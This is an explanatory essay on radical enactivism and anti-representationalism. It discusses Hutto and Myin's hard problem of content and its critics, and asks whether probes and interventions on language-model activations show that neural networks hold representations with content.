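# Radical Enactivism, Anti-Representationalism and the Internal Representations of Neural Networks

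## What representation and content mean, and how researchers look inside neural networks

Anti-representationalism is a family of views in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science. It holds that some or all of cognition (perceiving, remembering, finding one's way) happens without inner representations, which are states inside the head that stand for things outside it. Most cognitive scientists assume otherwise. To explain how a person sees a cab coming and steps out of its way, they posit something in the brain that stands for the cab and try to work out what the brain does with it. Radical enactivism is a recent and fairly uncompromising form of anti-representationalism. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin set it out in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism* (2017).

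For a long time, the debate about representation used animals and people as its test cases. It now also uses artificial neural networks, the programs behind current chatbots. Researchers can read every number inside a trained network and change any of them while the program runs, and many who do so report finding representations of grammar, the state of a board game, or places on a map. But philosophers and machine-learning researchers do not always mean the same thing by "representation", and much of the argument depends on a few distinctions that each side tends to take for granted.

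### Vehicle and content

Suppose a card pinned to a tree stump reads "This tree lived for forty years." The sentence is a representation, since it stands for something other than itself. Philosophers distinguish its vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical item that carries the message. Here it is ink; in a brain it might be a neuron or a pattern of firing. The content is how the vehicle represents things as being, here that the tree lived for forty years. Content has correctness conditions, which are the conditions under which the representation would be true or accurate. The sentence on the card is true if the tree lived for forty years. If the tree did not, the sentence is false, but it is still meaningful and still about the tree.

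Vehicle and content can vary separately. Someone could write the same sentence in pencil or in French without changing its content. If someone moved the card to the next stump, the same ink would be about a different tree. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, adds that a representation has all its effects through its vehicle, a point that matters a great deal for computers. The ink reflects light into a reader's eye, and the fact that the ink is about a tree plays no separate part in the optics.

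"Content" also has wider uses. The concept of a dog has dogs as its content without asserting anything about them, and an order has a content that people can carry out or ignore. The dispute with Hutto and Myin is about content that can be true or accurate. Thompson (2018), in his review of *Evolving Enactivism*, quotes their definition that to be in a contentful state is to take "things to be a certain way such that they might not be so". Thompson finds this too narrow, because he thinks an animal's perception can have non-representational content, but the main arguments depend on Hutto and Myin's definition.

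### The rings in the stump

In a seasonal climate a tree usually adds one ring a year, so the number of rings goes up with the tree's age. This kind of reliable link between two things is called covariance, and philosophers also call it natural information. Smoke covaries with fire in the same way. Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, quotes Hutto and Myin's formula, on which one state of affairs carries information about another if and only if the two covary lawfully, or reliably enough. On a looser version that uses probability, A indicates B if B is more likely given A than it would be otherwise. For example, having forty rings indicates that a tree is about forty years old, because most trees with forty rings are about that age and few trees picked at random in a forest are.

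The link between rings and years can fail. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, points out that a tree that survived several severe droughts and fires may have fewer rings than years. Suppose this one lived for forty-three years and has forty rings. The card is then false, but it is hard to see how the stump could be, since forty rings are just what those forty-three years, droughts included, produced in that tree. If a forester counts the rings and announces "forty", the mistake is the forester's. Specialists in tree-ring dating know that rings can be missing and that a tree sometimes grows a false one, so they correct their own inferences by matching samples from many trees before they assign any dates.

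One could reply that rings are *supposed* to match the years, at least in normal weather, and that the droughts made them go wrong. Martínez responds by asking who decides what counts as normal. If observers decide, the rings represent age only for observers. He adds that no later process in the tree uses the rings as a record of the tree's age, whereas a representation, on a common view, has both something that produces it and something that uses it.

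Dretske talks about stumps differently. In *The Metaphysics of Information*, he writes that the rings in a stump "say" that the tree is forty years old, and he treats information as being about something. But he insists that information has to be true. False information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck, he argues, while a false representation is still a representation. So the drought-stricken stump carries no information that the tree lived for forty years, and the card misrepresents its age. His vocabulary differs, but he draws the same distinction, since only the card can be wrong.

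Covariance differs from content in two further ways. First, covariance is symmetric. If tree rings covary with years, then years covary with tree rings, but a card can represent a tree without the tree representing the card. Second, a single state can covary with many things without being about all of them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) retells the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument about a brain state that is normally caused by dogs but also by a horse in bad light. If the state meant whatever causes it, it would mean "dog, or horse in bad light", and responding to the horse would not be an error. The state also covaries with the light the dog reflects and with the image on the retina, so the correlations alone don't establish that it is about the dog.

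Few people in this debate think that covariance alone is enough for content. In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin call the task of getting from covariance to content, using only what natural science provides, the hard problem of content. In a paper against Hutto and Myin, Miłkowski explicitly agrees that covariance is not enough, but he disagrees with them about what else is needed and whether philosophers have already supplied it.

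### What goes on in a language model

A neural network is a program made of simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. The network learns the weights during training, and they stay fixed afterwards. A layer's activation is the list of numbers its neurons produce, one per neuron, and it changes with every input. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

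A language model is a network that engineers train on text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the task is to predict the next one. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, put it formally, the network computes the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a well-trained model gives a high probability to "be". To train a model, engineers need a measure of how bad its predictions are, called the loss. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a loss of about 0.69, and 0.9 gives about 0.11.

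Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. For each weight, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Nobody programs rules of grammar into the network. If the trained network handles grammar, it does so through weights that were adjusted to improve prediction, and researchers have to find out afterwards how those weights do it.

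In most current models, each token starts as a fixed vector, the same wherever the token occurs, and each layer then revises that vector based on the other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "class" can influence the vector for "it". Machine-learning researchers call nearly any of these intermediate vectors a "representation", using the word more loosely than philosophers do.

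### Directions, probes and interventions

A language model completing "The keys to the cabinet" should choose "are" rather than "is", because the subject, "keys", is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The network may contain a trace of whether the subject is singular or plural.

A simplified layer might have just three neurons, though real ones have thousands. Its activation might be (2, −1, 3) for the sentence about the keys and (−1, 4, 0.5) for the same sentence with "key" in place of "keys". The dot product measures how far each activation extends along a direction in this three-dimensional space, such as (0.6, 0, 0.8). To calculate it, we multiply the activation and the direction entry by entry and add the results.

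- For "keys": (2 × 0.6) + (−1 × 0) + (3 × 0.8) = 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6
- For "key": (−1 × 0.6) + (4 × 0) + (0.5 × 0.8) = −0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.2

If plural subjects regularly give high values and singular subjects low ones, the direction is a linear feature, meaning a direction in the network's activations whose strength tracks a property that people can name. A feature can be spread across several neurons, as this one is across the first and third. Many researchers suspect that large networks fit in more features than they have neurons by using directions nearly at right angles to one another.

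*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers sometimes use "feature" for the direction and sometimes for the property in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction is a candidate vehicle, and the property belongs to the direction's content, if it has any. A paper can therefore seem to establish what a direction means just by calling it "a Golden Gate Bridge feature".

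The standard way to find a direction such as (0.6, 0, 0.8) is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a property from activations. For grammatical number, researchers would collect sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, record the activation for each, and fit a direction and a cut-off that separate the two groups. They would then test the probe on new sentences. High accuracy there means that the activation carries information about number in the covariance sense, as the rings in a stump carry information about the tree's age.

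A probe finds only properties that someone thought to look for. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few for any one input. They then inspect the inputs that strongly activate each direction and try to give the direction a name. Williams and colleagues note that the settings experimenters choose affect whether they get a few broad features or many narrow ones.

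A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe found. Number might be readable from a layer and make no difference to the output, just as a tree's rings show its age although the tree makes no use of them. Researchers test for use by intervention. They change an activation and see how the output changes. In the toy case, they could subtract 3.6 times the direction from the activation for "keys". That leaves (−0.16, −1, 0.12), whose dot product with the direction is zero, and the network continues its computation from there. If it predicted "are" before and now does no better than chance between "are" and "is", while the rest of its output stays the same, then later layers were relying on that direction. Researchers can also copy in an activation from another sentence, which they call patching, or push the activation further along the direction, which they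 call steering. Millière and Buckner cite work on real models by Lasri and colleagues (2022), who erased information about number from a model's activations and found that its verbs stopped agreeing reliably with their subjects.

### After both tests

An activation that passes both tests has a stronger claim to be a representation than a tree ring does, because it covaries with a property of the sentence and a later part of the network responds to it. Still, Millière and Buckner, who are broadly sympathetic to the idea that language models have representations, deny that the two tests are enough. The tests don't distinguish a state that is correct or incorrect about the subject from one that merely passes an effect along.

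A model's mistake does not by itself show that one of its activations misrepresented something. Suppose a sentence has a singular subject, the model produces a plural verb, and a probe reads "plural" from the activation. When researchers shift the activation to the singular side, the model produces the correct verb. Millière and Buckner count a result like this as evidence of misrepresentation, but only once a theory of content has supplied a standard of correctness. A sceptic can describe the same experiment without such a standard, by saying that an activation that usually occurs with plural subjects occurred this time with a singular one and had its usual effect. This is like a tree stump having forty rings after forty-three years, a mismatch that we would not call an error.

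If a probe finds a property in a network, and an intervention shows that the network uses it, have researchers found a state with content that can be true or false?

Many interpretability researchers treat the internal states of trained networks as representations in practice and leave open what fixes their content. Teleosemanticists hold that a state's content depends on what evolution or learning selected it to do, so error is a failure to do that job. Defenders of structural representation look for inner states whose parts mirror the relations among things in the world, as the parts of a map do, and which the system uses because of that likeness. Deflationists such as Egan accept that the vehicles, the states said to carry content, are real, but regard content as a gloss that theorists add to help explain them. Many ecological and embodied theorists doubt that cognition relies much on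 inner stand-ins for the world, since a fielder can catch a ball by running so that it appears to move at a constant speed, without computing where it will land. Radical enactivists hold that covariance, structural likeness and biological function can explain all cognition that does not involve language or other cultural symbols. They think content begins only with the public practices in which people hold one another to standards of truth.

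## Radical enactivism: minds without content before language

Enactivism began with *The Embodied Mind* (1991), in which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch described cognition as something living creatures do in dealing with their surroundings, rather than the construction of an inner picture of them. Hutto and Myin defend a deliberately minimal version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Enactivism*, they drop the idea, popular with other enactivists, that even the simplest organisms create meaning for themselves. They keep the idea that basic cognition consists of an organism's interactions with its environment, in which the brain plays only a part. They also hold that an organism's past interactions and present surroundings are enough to explain what it can do.

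Most of the controversy is about Hutto and Myin's negative claim, that basic cognition has no content. In a series of blog posts on their 2017 book, they find basic cognition in bacteria, plants, animals and people, and they think a good deal of human perceiving, imagining and remembering is basic. But they accept that some cognition does have content, and think it came later than the kind without. Someone who announces that the bridge is closed, for example, has said something true or false.

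### The hard problem of content

Their argument against content in basic minds goes roughly like this:

1. A state has content only if it represents things as being a certain way, and so can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate.
2. Covariance does not amount to content, as the tree rings showed.
3. Biological function brings in standards of success and failure, but not standards of truth.
4. Existing naturalistic theories of content rely on covariance, structural likeness (which Hutto and Myin think falls short much as covariance does) and biological function, alone or in combination.
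5. So no naturalistic theory yet explains how a basic mind could have content.

Hutto and Myin use the widely accepted point about covariance to set up a dilemma. A theorist who uses "information" to mean only covariance has a scientifically respectable notion that does not explain truth. If the theorist instead builds truth and reference into the notion, they have assumed what they needed to explain.

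The premise about function is much more contentious. A heart that stops pumping blood has failed at its function, but it isn't mistaken about anything. Hutto and Myin think the same holds for the workings of simple minds: "Biological normativity does not equate to norms of truth or accuracy." They say truth requires a creature to hold itself to a standard beyond its own success, as people do when they make claims to one another.

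Hutto and Myin have stated the conclusion in stronger and weaker forms. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* they wrote that informational content "is incompatible with explanatory naturalism", which seems to imply that nobody will ever find a naturalistic theory of content. In a later post, they say that the problem is impossibly hard only for naturalists who limit themselves to too few resources. The weaker version is easier to defend, but it can't show by itself that basic minds lack content, since someone might still produce the missing theory. So they also need to show that content would explain nothing in a basic mind even if we had a theory of it.

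### The frog and the fly

A frog sees a fly and snaps its tongue at it. According to teleosemanticists such as Ruth Millikan, the visual state that triggers the snap represents the fly, because states of that type helped the frog's ancestors catch flies and natural selection therefore preserved the mechanism that produces them.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor saw a problem with this. Where frogs evolved, the small dark things that moved past them were mostly flies, and flies were food. A frog that snapped at small dark moving things therefore ate as well as one that snapped at flies, or at food, so selection could not favour one over the others. In a passage that Thompson quotes from the 2017 book, Fodor says that what matters to Darwin is the number of flies eaten, "not what description you eat them under".

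This matters because the different descriptions give the frog's state different truth conditions. If someone flicks a black pellet past the frog and a poisonous fly later comes by, the frog snaps at both.

| If the frog's state means | Ordinary fly | Black pellet | Poisonous fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "small dark moving thing" | true | true | true |
| "fly" | true | false | true |
| "food" | true | false | false |

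The frog's neurons, tongue and ancestry are the same in every row, so facts about them don't seem to determine which row is right. If nothing does, then nothing determines whether the frog made a mistake about the pellet.

Some philosophers of biology, including Goode and Griffiths, reply that the descriptions don't compete. The state could mean all of them at once: small, dark, moving, nutritious and a fly. The pellet and the poisonous fly would then both count as errors. Hutto and Myin allow that this might work but raise two further objections. First, content that depends on what happened to a frog's ancestors can help explain why frogs have the mechanism, but it can't help cause the tongue to move. Second, they think the frog's sensitivity to its surroundings, plus the history of selection behind it, already explains the snap in full, so ascribing content to the frog would teach us nothing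 more about it.

The objection about moving the tongue is weaker than it looks. Egan points out that every representation has its effects through its vehicle, even a sentence on a card, which Hutto and Myin agree has content. The objection that content adds nothing is more serious, because it would stand even if Fodor's problem were completely solved. How far it extends beyond frogs depends on whether explanations without content work as well for more complicated creatures.

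### Was the problem solved long ago?

Miłkowski replies that the problem was "Solved (Long Ago)", as the subtitle of his paper puts it. He says the main naturalistic theories never claimed that covariance was content. His chief example is Dretske's 1986 account of misrepresentation, which says that a state *d*, by having a property G, means that *w* is F if *d* has the function of indicating the condition of *w* and performs this function partly by indicating, through being G, that *w* is F.

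Miłkowski applies this to hallucination. Neurons in the visual pathway have the function of indicating what is in view. When a person hallucinates a figure, these neurons fire as they would if a figure were there. They don't indicate a figure, because there is none and indication can't be false. But they still have their function, so they still have a content, namely what they would be indicating if they were working properly, and that content is false.

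Hutto and Myin can answer that this, like the stopped heart, is a failure of function and not a falsehood. Miłkowski thinks that indicating is a special kind of function, because an indicator already ascribes a property to something when it indicates *that w is F*. The dispute is then about what "indicates that" means. If it only means "reliably covaries with", a hallucination is a broken correlation. If it means that the neurons ascribe a property, they have truth conditions, but Hutto and Myin will say that the theory assumed content from the start.

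"Solved" seems too strong, then. The frog is still a problem, since its visual neurons might have the function of indicating flies, food or dots, and Miłkowski himself lists several faults in Dretske's account and says only that it solves the problem "in principle". He is more convincing on the burden of proof. Scientists use measurement in their explanations without first having a theory of it, and he thinks they can use representation in the same way. That is a good reason for neuroscientists to keep explaining things in terms of representations, but it leaves open whether the states they call representations have content.

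### Being directed at something without describing it

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a mental state can be about something or directed at it. *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition* (Schlicht and Starzak, 2019) points out that many philosophers and cognitive scientists treat intentionality and representation as more or less the same thing. Hutto and Myin separate them. On their view, the frog's snap is directed at the fly, but nothing in the frog describes the fly as a fly, a dot or a meal. They call this directedness without description ur-intentionality. If they are right, Fodor's question about which description the frog uses doesn't arise, because the frog doesn't use one.

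To explain how ur-intentionality could arise, they borrow most of teleosemantics. They keep the ideas that the history of selection explains which things a creature's responses target, and that correspondences between the creature's states and those of its environment explain why it succeeds more often than it would by chance. They reject only the claim that any of these states is true or false, and call the resulting theory "teleosemiotics".

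Matthen (2014), in *Debunking enactivism*, asks how this kind of cognition differs from wrestling. If I wrestle with the tallest man in Regina, Saskatchewan, I interact with him under no description, whether or not I know that he is the tallest man there. The wrestling isn't *about* him. Hutto and Myin's best answer is probably to appeal to the history of selection. The frog's response has the function of catching flies, so it can miss its target, whereas the bare physical contact between two wrestlers has no target. This answer distinguishes directedness from mere contact, but it makes their account depend heavily on biological function.

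Thompson objects to how narrowly Hutto and Myin use the word "content". Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, who start from descriptions of lived experience, think that even basic intentionality includes how a thing appears to the creature. To a hungry frog, a fly might stand out as something to snap at. Thompson would call that a content, although it isn't true or false and no inner symbol carries it. Hutto and Myin dismiss this usage as "lax and liberal" and likely to confuse, because most analytic philosophers tie content to correctness conditions. Thompson reasonably replies that a common assumption among analytic philosophers isn't an argument. But Hutto and Myin accept that things can look or feel a certain way to a creature without content in their sense, so much of this disagreement is about the word. Thompson's broader definition doesn't help to show that the frog's state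 is accurate.

Roberts (2013), reviewing *Radicalizing Enactivism*, questions whether Hutto and Myin can explain why a plate seen from an angle still looks round, or why a friend walking away doesn't seem to shrink. Some earlier enactivists explained this by saying that perceivers implicitly know how appearances change as they move. Hutto and Myin reject that explanation as too intellectual, and Roberts worries that on their view only language users could see the real shapes and sizes of things. They could say that an animal responds to the plate's shape without representing it, but Roberts finds little in the book about how that would work.

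### A young bird learns a song

In the comments under one of the blog posts, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson (not the Evan Thompson who reviewed the book) offered a more concrete test, based on how some birds learn to sing. A young bird listens to an adult tutor and may then not sing for months. It sings badly at first, but gradually brings its song closer to the tutor's by listening to itself. If researchers deafen the bird before it starts singing, it never gets the song right. Neurons in HVC, a brain region important for this learning, respond when researchers play the tutor's song. Thomson argued that the bird must have stored a representation of the tutor's song, because its brain needs something to compare its own attempts with.

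Myin agreed that the early listening changes the bird's brain and that those changes affect how it learns later. But he argued that covariation and structural correspondence explain all of this, and that talk of stored information adds nothing to a description of changed synapses. He called this "specificity without specification", a phrase he credits to the philosopher Ludger van Dijk. Thomson answered that systematic covariation *is* information. He thinks an inner map that also has a biological function and guides behaviour qualifies as a representation.

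Myin's description fits the facts, but it is less clear whether it also explains them. The bird changes its song when the song differs from the stored pattern, and stops when the two match. A theorist who leaves out content still has to mention the pattern, the comparison and the mismatch, so Thomson's word "template" seems fairly natural. Hutto and Myin can still deny that the pattern is true or false about anything. It may work more like a die for stamping coins, which makes each coin match it without describing any of them.

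Hutto and Myin take the same view of the brain in general. In another post, they discuss the philosopher Rosa Cao, who asked what a single neuron could represent if it were a receiver of messages. It deals only with the chemical signals that reach it, so its message would be something like "I'm active! I'm active!" She compares the neuron to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, who knows no Chinese but follows rules for producing Chinese replies. Cao allows that whole organisms use meaningful information. Hutto and Myin extend her conclusion about single neurons to all neural activity. They say that brains are sensitive to information but don't process it, since information isn't a substance that one part of the brain could pass to another. On their account, when things go well, neural activity keeps an animal's behaviour coordinated with features of the world by influencing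 what the animal does next.

### Learning, choice and action

The 2013 book relies on the example of robots that Rodney Brooks began building in the 1980s, one of which wandered around avoiding obstacles without a conventional map of the room. Matthen objects that robots like this store no information about their surroundings, whereas even very simple animals learn. The sea hare, a marine slug with about 20,000 neurons, can learn to withdraw its gill in response to a new signal. Matthen concedes that a change in one reflex may not require a separate representation. But a dog that has learned to expect food at five o'clock will sit by its bowl, whine, pester its owner and drool if the food doesn't come. The dog's brain seems unlikely to have rewired each of these behaviours individually, so Matthen infers that the dog has a single stored state that influences all of them.

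Animals also have to choose between activities. A hungry cricket looks for food and puts off mating, so the system that controls feeding must affect the one that controls mating. Matthen holds that the signals between such systems have meanings, like "I am hungry; this is not the time".

Hutto and Myin don't seem to have replied to Matthen directly, but their account of the brain suggests they would answer that a stored state can have many effects without having content, just as a stopcock controls every tap in a house without representing the water. The cricket's feeding system could likewise suppress its mating system without content.

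The stopcock example doesn't address another of Matthen's arguments. Suppose Sally believes that it is raining, and also that if it is raining, the match is off. We expect her to conclude that the match is off. Covariance can't explain why she does, because she might have one state that covaries with rain and another that covaries with the truth of the conditional without the two ever interacting. Matthen's explanation is that people are built so that their states interact in ways that respect the logic of the information those states carry. For him, this is what it means for a state to have content. He finds the same organisation in perception. A brain area that helps us recognise faces responds to circles, lines and an oval when they form a face, but not when they are scrambled. Similarly, when the brain combines vision and touch, it gives less weight to vision if the image is poor.

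This proposal challenges the fourth premise by adding the organisation of the whole system to covariance and function, without needing a mysterious extra kind of information. Hutto and Myin could reply that evolution and learning favour brains whose states interact in useful ways, and that the logic is only our description of the result. That is plausible for a face detector with a handful of inputs. It is harder to believe when a system combines its states correctly in many new cases, because the obvious explanation of its success is then that the conclusions are true whenever the premises are.

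### From imitation to claims

If basic minds lack content, Hutto and Myin must explain where content comes from. They start with creatures that attend to one another: one individual notices what another is looking at or reaching for, imitates the other, and adjusts when others respond. On their view, all of this is still ur-intentionality, directed at other animals instead of flies. Public symbols come next, along with norms for their use. Content appears when people begin to make claims, because someone who makes a claim represents things as being a certain way, regardless of what anyone says about them.

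A forester who counts a stump's rings and announces "forty" is making a claim about the tree's age. Other people can check the rings against samples from other trees and tell her she is wrong, and she accepts that the tree's real age decides the matter. A frog that misses a fly goes hungry, but it has not made a claim that another frog could dispute.

The claim that social practices create content threatens to be circular, because taking part in a practice requires cognition. If cognition requires intentionality, and intentionality requires content, then people needed content before they could have the practices. Hutto and Myin deny that intentionality requires content. They hold that learners bring ur-intentionality to the practice and acquire content by mastering it. This removes the circularity, and is probably the most important use they make of ur-intentionality. Enactivists disagree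 about whether content then marks a sharp change. Hutto and Myin speak of "kinks" in the evolutionary story but no gaps, while *From Deed to Word*, a paper that draws on Wittgenstein, argues that claim-making is a further extension of action and not different in kind.

Miłkowski accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard. He says that nobody has a complete naturalistic theory of truth for either English or vision. The logician Alfred Tarski defined truth for formal languages and doubted that the definition would work for natural ones. We can state truth conditions for simple English sentences, and vision scientists can state accuracy conditions for some simple perceptual states. Miłkowski concludes that either both have content or neither does, and that if neither does, nothing anyone says is true, including radical enactivism. Hutto and Myin reply that the difficulty of the hard problem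 depends on how narrow one's explanatory resources are. For language, they can draw on anthropology, developmental psychology and the study of other primates, as well as biology. This answers the charge of inconsistency, provided that those sciences can eventually explain how language has content.

Hutto and Myin admit that they have so far given only a broad outline of how content began. Thompson says they have offered "a proposal for an account" and have neglected existing research on how culture shapes thinking, such as Lev Vygotsky's. Froese (2014), who shares their opposition to representations, complained in his review of their earlier book that they also leave "organism", "interest" and "skill" undefined. Heras-Escribano (2025), in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, finds that they still assume the step from ur-intentionality to content instead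 of explaining it, and tries to fill the gap with ecological psychology, which studies how animals perceive opportunities for action. Hutto and Myin defend working piecemeal, by adapting other people's theories, and describe their case studies of perceiving, imagining and remembering as first attempts. Their critics are right that the account is incomplete, but this weakens the positive theory more than the hard problem of content, which would remain even if their own solution failed.

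### What radical enactivists could say about neural networks

Hutto and Myin do not appear to have written about deep learning or language models, so any application of their view to neural networks is a reconstruction. Their response to an activation that passes both a probe and an intervention is the easiest part to reconstruct. Such a result wouldn't surprise them, because they describe neurons as having "influencing and mediating, as opposed to representational, roles", a description that would fit the direction for plural subjects equally well.

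It is harder to say whether they would grant a network ur-intentionality. When they discuss how neurons became attuned to the world, they count individual development and learning as part of "evolution", and gradient descent resembles evolution in preserving whatever improves performance. But they model basic cognition on the activities of living things, and a language model has no body to keep alive. A strict radical enactivist might deny that a language model has any cognition of its own, but would still have to consider what it picks up from text that people wrote in order to make claims.

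Korbak (2019) uses language models to challenge Hutto and Myin. He argues that unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data that nobody has labelled with the right answers, can produce representations with content, and that their own account of how content emerged assumes an equivalent kind of bootstrapping. If so, they can't say that contentless creatures could acquire content by adjusting to one another but deny that a network could acquire it by adjusting to its data. Their best reply would be that people correct a claim by appeal to how things are, whereas the training program only measures how much probability the network gave to the next token.

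## Other ways of doing without representations

Many opponents of inner representations argue from worked examples rather than from the hard problem of content. They think scientists can explain a good deal of intelligent behaviour without mentioning content. Raleigh, in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, distinguishes a weak claim, that psychologists need not ascribe content to processes inside the head, from a strong one, that doing so is always a confusion. He reads Hutto and Myin as defending the strong claim, and he thinks their own account of where content comes from works against it. He borrows Daniel Dennett's example of a pocket calculator. The digits on its display mean numbers only because people use calculators to do arithmetic, but anyone explaining how the machine works will still say that this part does the subtracting and that part carries the one. If public practices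 can give the display content, Raleigh sees no obvious reason why they couldn't also give content to the parts behind it.

The weak claim depends on how well particular explanations work, so evidence can bear on it more directly. Its defenders also disagree about what to expect to find inside an intelligent system.

### Robots that look again

A conventional robot of the 1980s used its sensors to build a model of the room, planned a route through the model and then moved. This was slow, and the room could change before the robot had finished planning. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks described robots made of layers, each with its own connection from sensors to motors. In one of them, the lowest layer steered away from anything the sonar detected nearby. A second layer made the robot wander, and a third picked out distant places, headed for them and corrected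 for detours caused by the lowest layer. The higher layers could override the lower ones, but no layer built a central model for the others to use.

Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot can use its sensors to check whether a chair is in the way, and the information will be up to date. Some readers took him to be banning inner representations. Jordanous (2020), in a history also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later complaint about this reading. He was rejecting the kind of model that traditional AI expected, an objective inventory of individual things that the machine identifies and tracks over time. He did not object to a layer registering only the aspects of the world it needed for its own job.

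So a probe that finds "obstacle on the left" in a robot's network is consistent with Brooks's view. He would expect such a state to fade once the obstacle is out of range, and to affect little besides steering. It would count against his view if the network kept a record of where things are, updated it while they were out of sight, and used it for many different tasks. A recent theorem challenges his view more than any single probe does. According to the theorem, any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment.

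It is less clear what his view implies for a language model, which has no surroundings to look at. The nearest equivalent is the text so far. At each step the model can draw on the vectors for earlier tokens, so it might go back to the relevant words when it needs them. If so, we shouldn't find a running record of the situation the text describes, especially of facts the text never states.

### The arms of a steam engine

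An older example, which the philosopher Tim van Gelder used in 1995, has no sensors. It is James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running at a steady speed when its load or steam pressure changed. A vertical spindle turned with the engine's flywheel, and two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hung from the spindle. The faster the spindle turned, the further the arms swung outwards and upwards. A linkage connected the arms to the steam valve. When the engine ran too fast, the rising arms partly closed the valve and the engine slowed. When it ran too slowly, the arms dropped and let in more steam.

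Van Gelder contrasts this with a computer doing the same job. The computer would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the correction, adjust the valve and start again. It would need internal numbers standing for speed and pressure, whereas Watt's device has only moving parts.

It is tempting to say that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder calls this misleading, and the equation for the arms helps to show why:

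θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the arms' angle from the vertical, θ′ is how fast the angle is changing and θ″ is the arms' acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, and n is the gearing between engine and spindle, so nω is the spindle's speed. The first term on the right is the effect of the spindle's rotation, which swings the arms outwards. The second is the effect of gravity, g, which pulls arms of length l back down, and the third is friction, whose strength is r. A second equation gives the change in the engine's speed, which depends on θ because the arms control the valve.

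If the speed stays constant for long enough, the arms settle where θ″ and θ′ are both zero, at cos θ = g / (l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long, that is about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and about 60 degrees when it turns 60 times. If the spindle suddenly speeds up from 50 to 60, the arms are still near 44 degrees for a moment, and they are already acting on the valve as they swing outwards. Van Gelder concludes that even "correlation" is too crude a word for the relation between angle and speed, and that correlation would not be enough for representation anyway. His deepest objection is that the two quantities are "at all times both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior", a relation he thinks is too complex to describe as one thing standing in for another. He adds that people usually explain the governor without mentioning representations.

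Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that the arms do represent the speed. A flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to turn the speed into an angle that the linkage could use. Someone who didn't understand the device would need to be told this, with or without the word "representation". Bechtel agrees that correlation isn't enough, but he thinks the angle stands in for the speed because another component, the valve, uses it to respond to the speed.

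He doesn't think the lag is a problem either. If the arms are at 44 degrees while the spindle is doing 60 turns, they briefly misrepresent the speed, and a theory of representation ought to allow for misrepresentation. He cites Millikan's point that a state can represent something it has never covaried with. If we built an alarm to detect radiation leaks and there never was a leak, it would be wrong every time it went off, but it would still be representing a leak. As for mutual influence, he sees no reason why a stand-in can't help change the thing it stands for.

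I think Bechtel has the stronger argument if we accept the definition both men start from. Van Gelder himself says that a representation stands in for something and so enables a system to behave appropriately towards it, and the governor's arms do this. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a post on an ecological psychology blog by someone who had long liked the governor argument, moves towards Bechtel's view on this point.

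That victory is too easy, though. The arms would pass both of the tests that researchers apply to neural networks. Someone could estimate the engine's speed from the angle of the arms, as a probe does, and could then hold the arms up by hand and watch the engine slow down. Since hinged pieces of metal can pass, Millière and Buckner are surely right that the tests aren't enough. William Ramsey's job description challenge also requires showing that a state works as a representation and not merely as a cause.

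Bechtel suspects that dynamicists' real objection is to representations in the format of sentences. Van Gelder and his co-editor Robert Port allow that the states and trajectories of a dynamical system can represent things, but they deny that the system's rules operate on representations, since the rules operate on numbers. This description fits neural networks rather well. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), van Gelder sums up his position as the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, which he defends as an open empirical hypothesis.

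Van Gelder's deepest objection to representation, however, doesn't transfer easily to language models. When a typical current model processes a token, its earlier layers affect the later ones and never the reverse. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, which creates a loop, but the loop passes through the text. Van Gelder and Port grouped one-way networks with more classical approaches and counted networks with internal feedback as dynamical. If one layer sets a value and a later layer reads it without influencing the earlier one, the network is closer to the computer van Gelder imagined than to the governor. A network in which every attempt to isolate such a value failed, because everything depended on everything else at once, would fit his view much better.

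### What a second description would add

In *Anti-representationalism and the dynamical stance* (2000), the philosopher Anthony Chemero splits anti-representationalism into an ontological thesis, about whether cognitive systems have representations, and an epistemological one, about whether describing them in those terms helps to explain them. He shifts the focus to the second, and gives reasons to think that the first is false, at least on the assumptions that define the debate. He could therefore accept Bechtel's claim that the governor's arms are representations and still ask what calling them that adds once we have the equations.

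By the time of his 2009 book, *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science*, Chemero believed that representational accounts of embodied cognition were mistaken, but he declined to argue for this in the abstract, saying that "no one believes arguments like that". Instead, he tried to show what can be explained without representations. He expected experiments to settle most of the matter and, as Raleigh notes, was willing to let rival approaches flourish in the meantime.

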